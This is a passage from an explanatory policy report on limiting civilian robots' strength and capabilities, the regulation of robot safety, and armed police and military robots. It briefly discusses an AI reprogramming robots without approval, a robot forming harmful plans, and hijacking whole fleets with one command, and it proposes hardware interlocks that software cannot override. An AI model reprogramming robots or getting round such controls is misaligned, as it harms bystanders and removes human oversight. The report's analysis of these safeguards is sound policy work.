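Most of the damage in this scenario would come from the explosives and the fuel. With hijacked robots, the attacker wouldn't need to recruit drivers willing to die, but someone would still have to obtain the explosives and load them. Guarding the fuel tanks might therefore do as much good as limiting the robots. The table gives no probabilities, so it can't show which threats deserve the most money, but a buyer can still use it to check which threats a particular robot would add. An attacker could use a hijacked vacuum cleaner for little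 beyond spying and intimidation, but could use a hijacked humanoid to assault someone.

### Safe design, security and law

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the possible protections in a pyramid. The base is safe design. A robot should cope with damage and software faults, and if it can no longer work, it should move to a place where it can wait safely. The middle layer is security against hacking and tampering. The top layer is law, which includes liability, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous uses.

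Good design protects honest users from accidents, but a hacker can still misuse a well-designed robot. Security keeps hackers out but doesn't stop an owner who wants to hurt someone. Dealing with that owner requires either a law or a robot that physically can't do the harm.

Drones already have rules of this kind. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, reviewed robot policy in the United States, Britain and the EU. They report that drones in Britain must be able to land safely if they fail or lose contact, and that drones in the United States must broadcast their identity, location and altitude.

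### Giving a robot only what its task needs

The main design rule in the RAND paper is least functionality, which Vermeer and colleagues borrow from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the strength, speed, sensors and computing its task requires, and anyone who wants to add a capability has to justify it. The robot's capabilities need a new justification when it moves to a new setting, so a grip approved for a warehouse wouldn't automatically be acceptable in a nursery.

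Removing a capability from a robot's hardware is harder to undo than switching it off in software. An update might remove a software limit on how hard an arm can push, but it can't give a robot an arm it wasn't built with.

The paper lists nine example policies and suggests elsewhere that governments ban weapons on civilian robots. The table below combines related items and adds the main weakness of each.

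| Possible limit | What it helps prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on speed, range of motion and torque | hard blows and crushing | slower work, and some jobs become impossible |
| Software updates only at an authorised wired station | unnoticed changes to robots while they work | slower security repairs |
| Wireless messages only from authorised controllers | hijacking by outsiders | a stolen key still works |
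| Keep-out signals around people, aircraft or fuel tanks | robots entering dangerous places | attackers can jam or forge signals |
| Safe shutdown | a faulty robot running into people | false alarms interrupt useful work |
| A beacon that broadcasts location and status | robots that nobody can identify | owners become easier to track, and a hijacked robot can broadcast a false status |
| No AGI in the robot's controller | harmful plans made by the robot itself | nobody has an agreed test for AGI |
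| No AGI that builds or downloads controllers without human approval | an AI reprogramming robots | approval can become a routine click |
| No weapons on civilian robots | shootings by hijacked robots | kitchen knives and hot oil remain |

Some of these limits conflict. Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving robots too little on-board computing to run a large AGI model. But a robot that can't run its own AI has to take instructions from a server, so one command can reach every robot on that server.

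The ban on AGI would be hard to enforce. Vermeer and colleagues would still allow "artificial narrow intelligence", even if an AGI had generated it. A robot foundation model that accepts almost any household request is neither clearly narrow nor clearly AGI, and its maker would call it narrow. A regulator could instead approve a list of tasks and test whether the robot refuses everything else.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that there are few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options, because the capabilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings. They also doubt that governments could enforce broad bans, since legitimate makers might design around the wording and malicious ones would ignore it. The number of robots would also make inspection difficult. If 500 of 500,000 robots broke the rules, inspectors who checked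 a random 1% would find about five of them.

For these reasons, they want most limits to depend on the setting. A specialised vacuum cleaner could operate in homes and offices with few restrictions. Extra rules might apply near vulnerable people or on a military base. Even the vacuum cleaner would be banned from command centres and the Oval Office.

### A vacuum cleaner

A robot vacuum needs wheels, suction, sensors that detect walls and stairs, and enough computing to remember where it has cleaned. A 4 kg machine moving at 0.3 m/s has less than 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, so making it weaker would add little safety. Its camera, microphone and internet connection are more worrying, as shown by the flaw that exposed thousands of DJI vacuums.

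A maker can remove all three. A laser scanner measures the distance to the furniture without taking pictures. But a robot without a camera is worse at telling a cable from a shadow, and may drag pet mess across the carpet. If the robot has no internet connection, the owner can't start it from work, and the maker can't fix faults remotely. Many households would accept that, and a regulator could require a model to keep cleaning when its owner disconnects it from the internet.

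Least functionality is also useful when a maker wants to add a feature. Roborock's Saros Z70 vacuum has a folding arm that can lift objects of up to 300 g, such as socks. It could also lift many kitchen knives, though only at floor level. The hazard is small, but the maker should still have to explain why the arm needs to lift 300 g rather than 100 g.

### A care robot that lifts people

Lifting an 80 kg person from a bed to a wheelchair takes 785 newtons. The factory limit for pressing on a trapped chest is 140 newtons, so a robot strong enough to lift the person can press with more than five times the permitted force. If engineers cap its total force at 140 newtons, it can lift only 14 kg.

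The robot also has to be heavy. If it holds the person half a metre in front of its front wheels and its own centre of mass is 30 cm behind them, it needs a mass of at least 133 kg to avoid tipping forward. A wider base allows a lighter robot but may not fit beside a bed.

A robot that lifts a person doesn't need to move fast. Raising the person at 5 cm/s takes only about 39 watts, and gears can keep the arms from moving faster than 10 cm/s. At that speed, the contact formula used for the example humanoid gives a force of about 58 newtons when 20 kg of moving arm hits a chest, well within the 280-newton limit for a brief knock. Limiting the speed removes most of the danger from blows but makes the transfer slower. It doesn't prevent crushing, because a slow arm can push just as hard.

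Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting an elder-care robot's range of motion and grip strength so that it doesn't pinch people. This would work well for its hands, because broad, padded forearms can support a body without gripping it, and a mechanical stop can keep them from closing around a chest. But the robot then couldn't fasten a button or hand someone a glass.

The direction of the force also matters. A ceiling hoist lifts a person in a sling with a cable, which can't push anyone down, so the hoist can be strong enough to lift with much less danger of crushing. However, the hoist works only under its rails, and a carer usually has to fit the sling, so it is much less useful to a person who wants to get out of bed without waiting for a carer.

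Even stopping the robot is difficult, because it may drop the person if it releases its joints when the power fails. An 80 kg person falling 60 cm releases about 470 joules, nearly as much as the example humanoid does when it falls. The robot therefore needs brakes that hold without power and a hand-operated control that lowers the person slowly.

A sensible limit for this robot is to allow full force only upwards, at low speed, and after sensors in both forearms detect a correctly supported body. All other movements would be limited to 140 newtons. This reduces the chance of injury without making the robot useless, but it relies on sensors. It would also prevent the robot from picking up someone who had fallen in an awkward position, which may be when they need help most.

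### The example humanoid in a home with children

Suppose a family wants the example humanoid to tidy toys, load the dishwasher and fold laundry. These tasks need two hands, a reach from the floor to a worktop, and enough strength to carry a 5 kg laundry basket. They don't require the robot to lift an adult, move its hands quickly or walk on two legs. The maker could build lower limits on torque and hand speed into the safety computer with little drawback beyond slower work.

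Replacing the legs with a broad wheeled base would prevent most falls, but the robot couldn't climb stairs. A family in a flat would lose almost nothing, while a family with bedrooms upstairs might need a second robot or have to carry the laundry themselves.

A weight limit doesn't prevent accidents with hot liquids. A full 1.7-litre kettle weighs less than 3 kg, so a robot that can carry the laundry can also carry boiling water. The family can keep kettles, knives and medicines behind latches the robot can't open, a precaution that works even if its AI makes a mistake. But the robot then can't cook, make tea or fetch someone's tablets, and these may be the jobs the family most wanted done.

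A regulator can also compare the work lost to a limit with the injuries it prevents. In the invented example of 10,000 robots in homes, children and frail people suffered about 29 of the 36 serious injuries a year. If the robots sat down whenever a child or frail person was near, the fleet would lose up to a tenth of its contact hours, which is 1.46 million hours of work a year, or about 50,000 hours for each serious injury prevented.

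Each prevented injury costs $250,000 if an hour of housework is worth $5, and $1.5 million if it is worth $30. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at over $13 million and a serious injury at roughly a tenth of that, so the limit is clearly worthwhile at $250,000 per injury and roughly breaks even at $1.5 million. The real cost should be smaller, since the robot can do much of the work while the children are in bed. The calculation assumes that the robot always detects a child in time. If it misses one approach in ten, about three of the 29 injuries remain.

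### Who must prove what in Europe

In Europe, the maker has to show that a machine is safe before selling it. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, explains that a machine must be safe in its intended use and in other conditions the maker can reasonably foresee. For a home robot, those conditions surely include a child climbing on it.

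Makers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. One is safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is arguable whether that covers a model that stops learning before the robot is sold. A maker might also avoid the outside assessment by running the safety functions on a simple independent computer. That would be good engineering, but no outsider would then have to test the AI that decides where the robot pours hot water from a kettle.

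According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the farm-machinery trade association CEMA, makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour must consider how the machines will behave after sale, including their tasks and the space they move in. Makers must also store data each time safety software makes a decision.

The regulation doesn't cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the European Union's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The exclusion almost certainly applies to a connected vacuum cleaner, but it's unclear whether a humanoid counts as a household appliance. The example company rents the same model to shops, so meeting the machinery rules everywhere would be wise.

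In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products until 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and told the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by the same date. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machinery has no equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record to explain why.

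EUROGIP replies, in effect, that the EU is moving the duties rather than abolishing them, and that the general safety requirements still apply. The logging rule also weakens the forklift example, because from January 2027 there should be at least some record of the brake's decisions. But a log doesn't prove that a maker used good training data or tested the AI properly, so the critics are right that there is a gap.

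The care robot may be treated differently because the AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, which in Europe generally include patient hoists, if their safety depends on AI and the device rules require an outside assessment. Under a grace period, a company that lawfully sells one unit before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If a robot gets new software every month, it will be hard to tell when its design has changed significantly.

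If a robot still hurts someone, the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies if the robot reached the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or the product obviously malfunctioned. The court can also ease the burden of proof when the technology is too complex for the person to explain. The directive treats software as a product and covers harm from updates that the maker controls. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer.

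### China and the United States

Early in 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for standards specific to humanoids, with safety and ethics as one of six parts. The framework is mainly a plan for standards still to be written, and most Chinese robot standards are recommendations unless a law makes them compulsory. Perlo and colleagues expect China to produce some of the world's most comprehensive rules for AI-controlled robots. They note that it has already announced rules on remote updates for autonomous vehicles, because such updates can hide defects or introduce new ones. A similar rule for humanoids would cover a risk that standards for single machines miss.

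The United States does not generally require makers to prove that a household humanoid is safe before selling it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts after sale, and to force a recall it must show that the product is a substantial hazard. The Food and Drug Administration may require evidence before sale if a care robot counts as a medical device. The FCC's restrictions on foreign-made robots apply before sale but don't limit how hard a robot can hit someone.

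States have filled some gaps by setting simple weight and speed limits for delivery robots. Virginia's 2017 law allowed robots of up to 50 pounds on pavements at up to 10 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows up to 550 pounds at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. The heaviest, fastest robot allowed in Pennsylvania would have about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 16 times the 230 joules possible under Virginia's original limits.

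| Rule | Who must show what | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | the maker shows before sale that the machine is safe | one model, including its safety software |
| EU AI Act | the maker shows that high-risk AI meets rules on data, accuracy and human oversight | the AI in some products, such as medical devices |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | the maker shows that a connected product is secure | one model and the maker's servers that it needs to work |
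| EU product liability | the injured person proves a defect, with help from presumptions | one injury, including harm from software |
| Chinese humanoid standards | the maker, where a standard is compulsory or a buyer asks for it | parts, AI and whole robots |
| US consumer safety law | the regulator shows a hazard, usually after sale | one model |
| FCC Covered List | the maker shows that a listed robot deserves an exemption | new foreign-made models |
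| US state liability law | the injured person usually proves a defect | one injury |

None of these rules limits how many robots one command can reach. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because it covers servers as well as the robot, but a company could comply and still let one employee update 10,000 machines. California's robotaxi permits are a better model, since the state can restrict a company's whole fleet at once. A regulator could similarly require a licence to operate more than, say, 1,000 connected humanoids, and make the operator demonstrate its staged updates and emergency stop.

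### What the rules still leave out

Perlo and colleagues see certification as the first gap. Driverless cars mostly stay on roads, so a regulator can describe where they must work, but a general-purpose robot might enter homes, shops and schools. Laboratories that test the materials and locks of consumer products aren't equipped to judge a robot's AI, and it's often unclear which regulator is responsible. Perlo and colleagues want makers to state how they trained a robot, which settings they designed it for and how it performed in safety tests. A government could then make it illegal to use the robot in other settings. For the example humanoid, a certificate might allow laundry and tidying on one floor but exclude hot liquids.

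They also found few reliable tests for robots and no law requiring companies to use them. Tests such as ASIMOV-2.0 have since improved the situation, but companies can still choose the test that suits them.

The rules on monitoring robots after sale are also vague. The Machinery Regulation requires that it be possible to correct a machine "at all times", but Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means controlling it in real time, sending an update or something else, and who would do it. They also call the EU's rules on records contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months. This seems a minor problem, since keeping the data for a year satisfies both.

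Responsibility is harder to settle when several companies are involved. If the example robot burns a child after an AI supplier changes its model, the supplier, the maker and the rental company can all blame one another. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 partly avoids this problem by making a named company responsible for how a car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues recommend a similar role for other robots. The rental company would be the natural choice for the example fleet, because it decides which homes get a robot and when to install an update. It could use a contract to recover its costs from the supplier.

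Perlo and colleagues add that hardly any government policy deals with the harms robots could cause even when they work well, such as mass job losses among manual workers or people becoming emotionally dependent on a machine. Least functionality does little to prevent these harms, because a robot with no more strength than it needs can still replace a cleaner.

### Whether limits hurt the people robots could help

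Strict limits can harm old and disabled people by denying them help. Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne followed people over 90 in Cambridge for a year and reported in 2008 that 30% of those who fell had lain on the floor for an hour or more. A robot that could lift them safely would help them greatly. A rule that kept it off the market would cause harm, which would not appear in accident statistics.

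A regulator should therefore compare the robot with the help people already have, which may be an exhausted relative or nobody. It should also distinguish between risks that users choose and risks they impose on others. An adult who understands the danger might reasonably want a robot to lift them without a carer present. But a visiting grandchild hasn't agreed to the risk of being hurt by the robot, and neighbours haven't agreed to the risk of a hijacker reaching every robot in the city. This supports looser limits on lifting than on remote control, although someone with dementia may be unable to give meaningful consent.

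Industry's main objection is cost. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated products from the AI Act's direct rules, arguing that a second layer of oversight would be expensive duplication. Fixed costs also favour large makers. A $5 million test programme adds $250 to the cost of each robot for a company that sells 20,000, but $10,000 for one that sells 500. Since Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, expensive tests could strengthen the makers that American officials worry about.

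Vermeer and colleagues take this seriously, because they think Chinese dominance would itself increase the security risk. They suggest that foreign makers might have to meet the same standards before selling robots in the United States. This would protect careful American companies from cheaper, less safe foreign robots at home, but not in other countries. Governments could reduce the burden on small makers by paying for shared test laboratories, and Perlo and colleagues suggest a national one.

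The strongest reply to the cost argument is that, as Vermeer and colleagues point out, changing a design is cheap while the industry is young and much harder once millions of robots and their owners depend on it. A maker can add a separate safety computer to next year's model for the price of some electronics and testing, but adding one to 10,000 robots already in people's homes would mean sending a technician to each one.

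## What changes when a robot carries a weapon

The limits proposed for civilian robots mostly concern mass, speed and strength, because these determine how hard a robot can hit someone. These limits are nearly irrelevant when a robot carries a gun. The bullet's energy comes from the powder in the cartridge, so a small, weak robot can kill as easily as a large one.

### Why a gun makes size irrelevant

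The 60 kg example robot releases about 500 joules when it falls over. A common 9 mm pistol bullet weighs 8 g and leaves the barrel at about 350 m/s, so it carries ½ × 0.008 × 350², or 490 joules. The US Army's rifle manual lists the M16A2's muzzle velocity as 3,100 feet per second (945 m/s). A 4 g bullet at that speed carries nearly 1,800 joules.

The bullet does far more damage than a falling robot with the same energy because it strikes a much smaller area. In the table below, the area hit by the falling robot is a rough guess, and "reach" is the distance at which a trained shooter can usually hit a person.

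| What hits the person | Energy | Area | Energy per cm² | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example robot falling | 500 J | about 100 cm² | 5 J | about 2 m |
| 9 mm pistol bullet | 490 J | 0.64 cm² | 770 J | about 50 m |
| 5.56 mm rifle bullet | 1,790 J | 0.26 cm² | about 7,000 J | about 500 m |

The difference in reach matters even more. The falling robot endangers about 13 square metres of floor, while a robot with a rifle endangers about 785,000 square metres on open ground and can fire repeatedly.

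Unitree's Go2, a four-legged robot, weighs about 15 kg and costs $1,600, according to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. The recoil from one rifle shot, including the escaping gas, would push a robot of that size and its rifle backwards at about 0.3 m/s. That would spoil the aim of the next shot but probably wouldn't knock the robot over. Pulling the trigger takes 25 to 40 newtons, well below the 140 newtons that the factory limits allow on a trapped hand, so a safety computer that monitors only speed and force wouldn't stop a robot from shooting someone.

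### Who fires, and whether software could replace them

Whether a robot is armed, whether a person aims and fires the weapon, and whether a software change could remove the need for that person are three separate questions. News reports often blur them by describing any robot with a gun as a killer robot.

On a typical remote-controlled gun, the robot sends camera pictures to a screen. An operator lines up the target and presses a button, which sends a digital message that makes a motor pull the trigger. The motor responds the same way whether the message comes from a person or a program. If engineers add software that recognises people in the pictures, the robot can aim and fire without an operator, and a remote update could install that software overnight.

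Hardware can make it much harder to fire a robot's gun by changing its software. Engineers can wire the trigger so that it works only while someone holds down a button on a separate transmitter, whose signal doesn't pass through the robot's computers. New software on the robot can't fire the gun on its own, although it could still steer the barrel towards the wrong person. An inspector can check the wiring by unloading the gun, switching off the transmitter and trying to move the trigger from each of the robot's computers.

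A humanoid can use the same fingers and software to hold a cup and to pull a trigger. If its hands are good enough, anyone can arm it by giving it a gun, and a ban on weapon mounts wouldn't prevent that.

### Police robots

On 7 July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then barricaded himself in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police put about a pound of C-4 explosive on the arm of a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. People made every decision. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

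San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 to let police use robots with explosives as a last resort when lives were in imminent danger. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later, prohibited lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. The board had voted only because of a 2021 California law, which doesn't ban armed robots but requires police to get approval in public from elected local bodies to use military equipment, including remote-controlled vehicles.

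Some police robots already carry a device close to a gun, called a disruptor, which bomb squads use to break bombs apart by firing water or a shotgun shell. In 2022, police in Oakland, California, discussed keeping the option to fire live shotgun rounds from one at a person, which would have turned the tool into a weapon by changing only the ammunition and the department's policy. They later dropped the idea.

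Other departments have accepted robots on condition that they stay unarmed. In 2023, Los Angeles accepted a donated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, under a policy that bars weapons. In March 2024, Massachusetts police sent an unarmed Spot into a house in Barnstable, where a barricaded man hit it with three shots that might otherwise have struck an officer.

### Weapons in private hands

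In February 2021, the art collective MSCHF fitted a paintball gun to a Spot robot and let the public take turns controlling it over the internet, against Boston Dynamics' wishes. In July 2022, a video showed a machine gun firing by remote control from the back of a robot dog identical to Unitree's Go1, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker distances itself from Russian military convention* (2022).

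Americans can also buy such a machine ready-made. In 2024, Throwflame began selling the Thermonator, a four-legged robot with a flamethrower, for $9,420. The company says the robot throws flames up to 30 feet (9 m). The owner steers and fires it by remote control. Federal law doesn't treat flamethrowers as firearms, and few states restrict them.

Consumer drones are probably the larger danger, because they are cheap and common and can fly over a fence. In 2015, a teenager in Connecticut posted a video of a drone firing a pistol, and Mexican drug gangs have since dropped explosives from drones. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes how soldiers in Ukraine first used commercial drones to look for the enemy and soon adapted them to carry explosives. A person still chose the target in these cases.

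### Armed robot dogs in China and the United States

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot leading infantry and firing a rifle mounted on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. The robot was remote-controlled and bore Unitree's name, according to NZ Herald's *China’s army tests gun-toting version of robot dog*. A Chinese soldier said it could "conduct a firepower strike after discovering the enemy". That could describe a robot that finds and shoots people by itself, which the footage did not show.

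In November 2024, China's army invited bids for AI-controlled robot dogs to look for threats and clear explosives, according to Bursa's *DeepSeek şi câinii-roboţi, armele Chinei în caz de război*, which cites a Reuters investigation. Neither job requires a gun, but a robot that finds threats by itself already has much of the software it would need to aim at them.

The American company Ghost Robotics supplies four-legged robots to US special forces, and arms manufacturers have fitted guns to some of them. In 2024, US Marine special forces were evaluating Ghost robots with a gun system from Onyx Industries that detects and tracks targets automatically. The software does most of the operator's work, but Onyx says a person still has to decide whether to fire.

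Walking robots have attracted attention, but Reuters found in August 2026 that they were not yet widely deployed on battlefields. Robots on wheels or tracks, which are cheaper and don't fall over, handle most robot tasks there.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) gives the defence ministry's monthly figures, which add up to about 171,000 missions in ten months. Ukraine contracted 25,000 of these robots in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026).

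Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry food, ammunition or wounded soldiers. *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) reports that about 19 in 20 tasks are supply or evacuation in the units that rely on the robots most. Armed robots usually carry a remotely operated turret. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* counts only "dozens" of assault missions, but that figure leaves out defensive work and mine-laying.

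Ukrainian officers say that one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025. Kirichenko reports that it was remote-controlled and that soldiers serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. Mykola Zinkevych, an officer in the corps that made the 45-day claim, says that Russian soldiers had surrendered to his unit's robots and drones a few months earlier, while the operator sat miles away. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) write in *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that it is hard to corroborate that this was the first capture of its kind.

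During an offensive called Operation Vivaldi, small robots fired grenade launchers at Russian shelters, then drove in and blew themselves up. The corps that sent them says the defenders believed an infantry squad was attacking. Centrum.cz's *Útočná skupina bez jediného člověka* (2026) points out that the corps published no casualty figures for that strike, so nobody outside the corps can judge how well it worked.

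The largest reported robot attack came in late October. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) relays a Russian account in which 28 Ukrainian robots advanced, 20 with grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives, before drones stopped them. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. David Axe, in *Роботи замість піхоти* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), treats it as confirmed but agrees that it apparently failed. He notes that some models cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, losing all 28 would cost $840,000 and kill no Ukrainians, so the army can afford to try again.

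Russia uses ground robots too. Ukraine says its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and late November, about 12 a day, and that it has video of each strike, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026). Even if the count is too high, ground robots near the front do not last long.

It is also hard to replace infantry with ground robots. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that the robots would probably struggle to hold territory, as tanks do without infantry. Kirichenko adds that soldiers still have to clear buildings after enemy troops slip into a town.

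According to these accounts, people still control Ukraine's armed ground robots. One company commander told News Anyway that humans have to supply "judgment, control, and responsibility". But an operator can't supply these when the signal is jammed, so armies have a strong reason to let the robot finish an attack by itself. Some of Ukraine's flying drones can already identify and target objects autonomously, according to Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*.

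### Humanoids offered to armies

The San Francisco company Foundation Future Industries sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in early 2026. The company says this was the first deployment of humanoids in a combat zone, and that the trial showed they could collect supplies. Thubron's *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield* reports that the robots can carry only about 44 pounds (20 kg), aren't waterproof and run out of power too quickly for wide use.

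Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc wants Phantom to use any weapon a person can. The company says the robot can already handle pistols, shotguns and M-16-type rifles, according to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), citing Euronews, says the robots mainly carry things for now and may use weapons from 2027. None of these reports describes a Phantom shooting at anyone.

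Foundation has $24 million in American military research contracts, which include weapons handling. The contracts pay for feasibility tests and aren't orders for robot soldiers. The company plans to build 30,000 robots a year, about half of what one research firm expects the whole humanoid industry to ship in 2026. That plan deserves little weight until Foundation has customers for the robots.

LeBlanc argues that a humanoid can enter bunkers that drones can't reach, and can use weapons an army already owns. The second advantage is real, but a humanoid body has many parts that can fail. Digi24 notes that a humanoid needs about 20 motors to move and that all of them have to work. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing during a mission, the chance that all 20 keep working is only about 82%. A gun turret on tracks needs far fewer motors.

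Foundation says it will follow the Pentagon's rules. Digi24 reports that these rules allow automated systems to engage only after a person authorises it, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive is looser. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each shot.

The last column of the table below is a judgement based on how the robots work, because makers and armies publish little about the firing circuits.

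| Robot | Weapon | Who aims and fires | Could software replace that person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas police robot, 2016 | explosive charge | police officers | not without new sensors and software |
| Thermonator | flamethrower | owner, by remote control | probably, with added software |
| Chinese robot dog, 2024 | rifle | operator, by remote control | probably |
| Ghost robots in the US Marine tests | rifle | a person, after software finds the target | yes, with a small change |
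| Ukrainian ground robots | machine guns, grenade launchers | operator, by remote control | probably, and jamming gives a reason to |
| Phantom | none reported in the Ukraine trial | a person would authorise, says the maker | yes, because the same software moves its hands |

### The makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) promised in a letter not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reported the letter first. The companies were responding to videos of people arming commercial robots, including Spot, according to *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022). The Robot Report confirms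 that some of the robots in the videos came from companies that signed.

The signers also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk. The letter, which ANYbotics published as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, provides for no penalties or outside inspector. It doesn't object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing, so an army can keep buying armed robots from other companies.

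Ghost Robotics didn't sign. According to a press report reposted by cur.at, its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, had said that the company sold only to the United States and allied governments and wouldn't dictate how they used the robots. Tesla didn't sign either, and AgiBot, now the largest humanoid maker, didn't exist yet.

The pledge can do little once a robot has been sold, as Unitree's record shows. The Chinese army's rifle-carrying robot appeared less than two years after Unitree signed. Unitree said it had no contract or business relationship with any military-related party, and no outsider has established how the army got the robot. When a Go1 lookalike with a rocket launcher was shown at a Moscow arms fair in August 2022, co-founder Chen Li blamed a reseller and said the company couldn't trace it. In June 2026, the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies,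 while Unitree maintained that its robots are for civilian use.

No public evidence shows that any of the six has itself mounted a weapon, so they may have kept their promise in the narrow sense, but it hasn't kept weapons off their robots. A maker that sells 18,000 four-legged robots a year, as Unitree did in 2025, can't watch each one, but it could require buyers to register and refuse repairs and updates to anyone who arms a robot. It could also disable an armed robot remotely, though this would give an intruder another way to disable the whole fleet.

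Technical features may not prevent a robot from being armed, because someone can bolt a radio-controlled gun to its back without connecting the gun to the robot's computer. The robot can then detect only an extra 5 kg, which could equally be a camera or a battery.

### Laws on arming robots

American law is clearer for drones than for robots on the ground. A 2018 federal law prohibits people from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it, and sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. In 2015, Nevada made it a crime to weaponise a drone, and North Dakota barred police from using drones with lethal weapons. North Dakota's legislators had started with a ban on all weapons but narrowed it, so it did not cover devices such as Tasers and pepper spray.

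These laws don't cover a robot that walks or rolls. Ordinary gun and assault laws apply to its owner, but usually only once the owner has an illegal gun or has threatened someone. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators proposed a broader law, supported by Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. It would have banned making, selling or operating a robot or drone with a mounted weapon, with fines of $5,000 to $25,000 and exceptions for the military, its contractors and bomb squads. The bill did not become law before the legislative session ended.

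From 29 December 2026, China will require a licence to export legged robots that weigh at least 80 kg, reach 20 km/h, or meet certain requirements for jumping, climbing or extreme temperatures, according to *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Most two-legged humanoids and many of Unitree's smaller models would not need a licence. The thresholds make sense for controlling the export of rugged military carriers, but a 15 kg robot can also carry a rifle, so a law meant to keep guns off robots has to cover the gun regardless of the robot's weight.

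### Whether police robots should be armed

Police have a serious argument for sending an armed robot to confront a gunman. No officer has to stand in the line of fire, so nobody has to shoot out of fear for their life. The robot can wait for hours while negotiators talk. In Dallas, the police chief said other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger.

An unarmed robot provides most of these benefits. It can carry a camera and a telephone into the building and be shot at instead of an officer, as in Barnstable. A weapon helps only in the rare cases when a gunman threatens other people and no officer can safely stop him. American law generally allows police to kill only someone who appears to threaten death or serious injury, and keeping officers out of danger removes one common reason for using deadly force.

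The main objection is that police may use force more often when it puts them at less risk. Expected deaths equal the number of confrontations times the chance that each ends in a killing. Suppose, for illustration, that police confront 100 armed people a year and kill 10 of them. If an armed robot halves the chance of a killing but police use it in 300 confrontations, some of which they would previously have waited out, 15 people die. The robot would reduce deaths only if there were fewer than 200 confrontations.

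There are too few cases to measure this effect in policing. In survey experiments published in 2015, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans more willing to support military attacks by drones than by ground troops. The October attack in Ukraine fits this pattern, because few commanders would send 28 soldiers across open ground in daylight. Both situations are very different from a police siege, where officers answer to courts and local voters, but they make the objection plausible.

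On balance, police should use unarmed robots freely in sieges and leave weapons off them. If a city allows an exception, a senior officer should approve each use, and a person should fire the weapon through a separate transmitter that the robot's software can't imitate. The city should also publish a record of every deployment of the armed robot, including those that end peacefully. A count of killings alone wouldn't show whether police had begun sending it to calls they used to settle by waiting.

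## Deciding whether and how to restrict autonomous weapons

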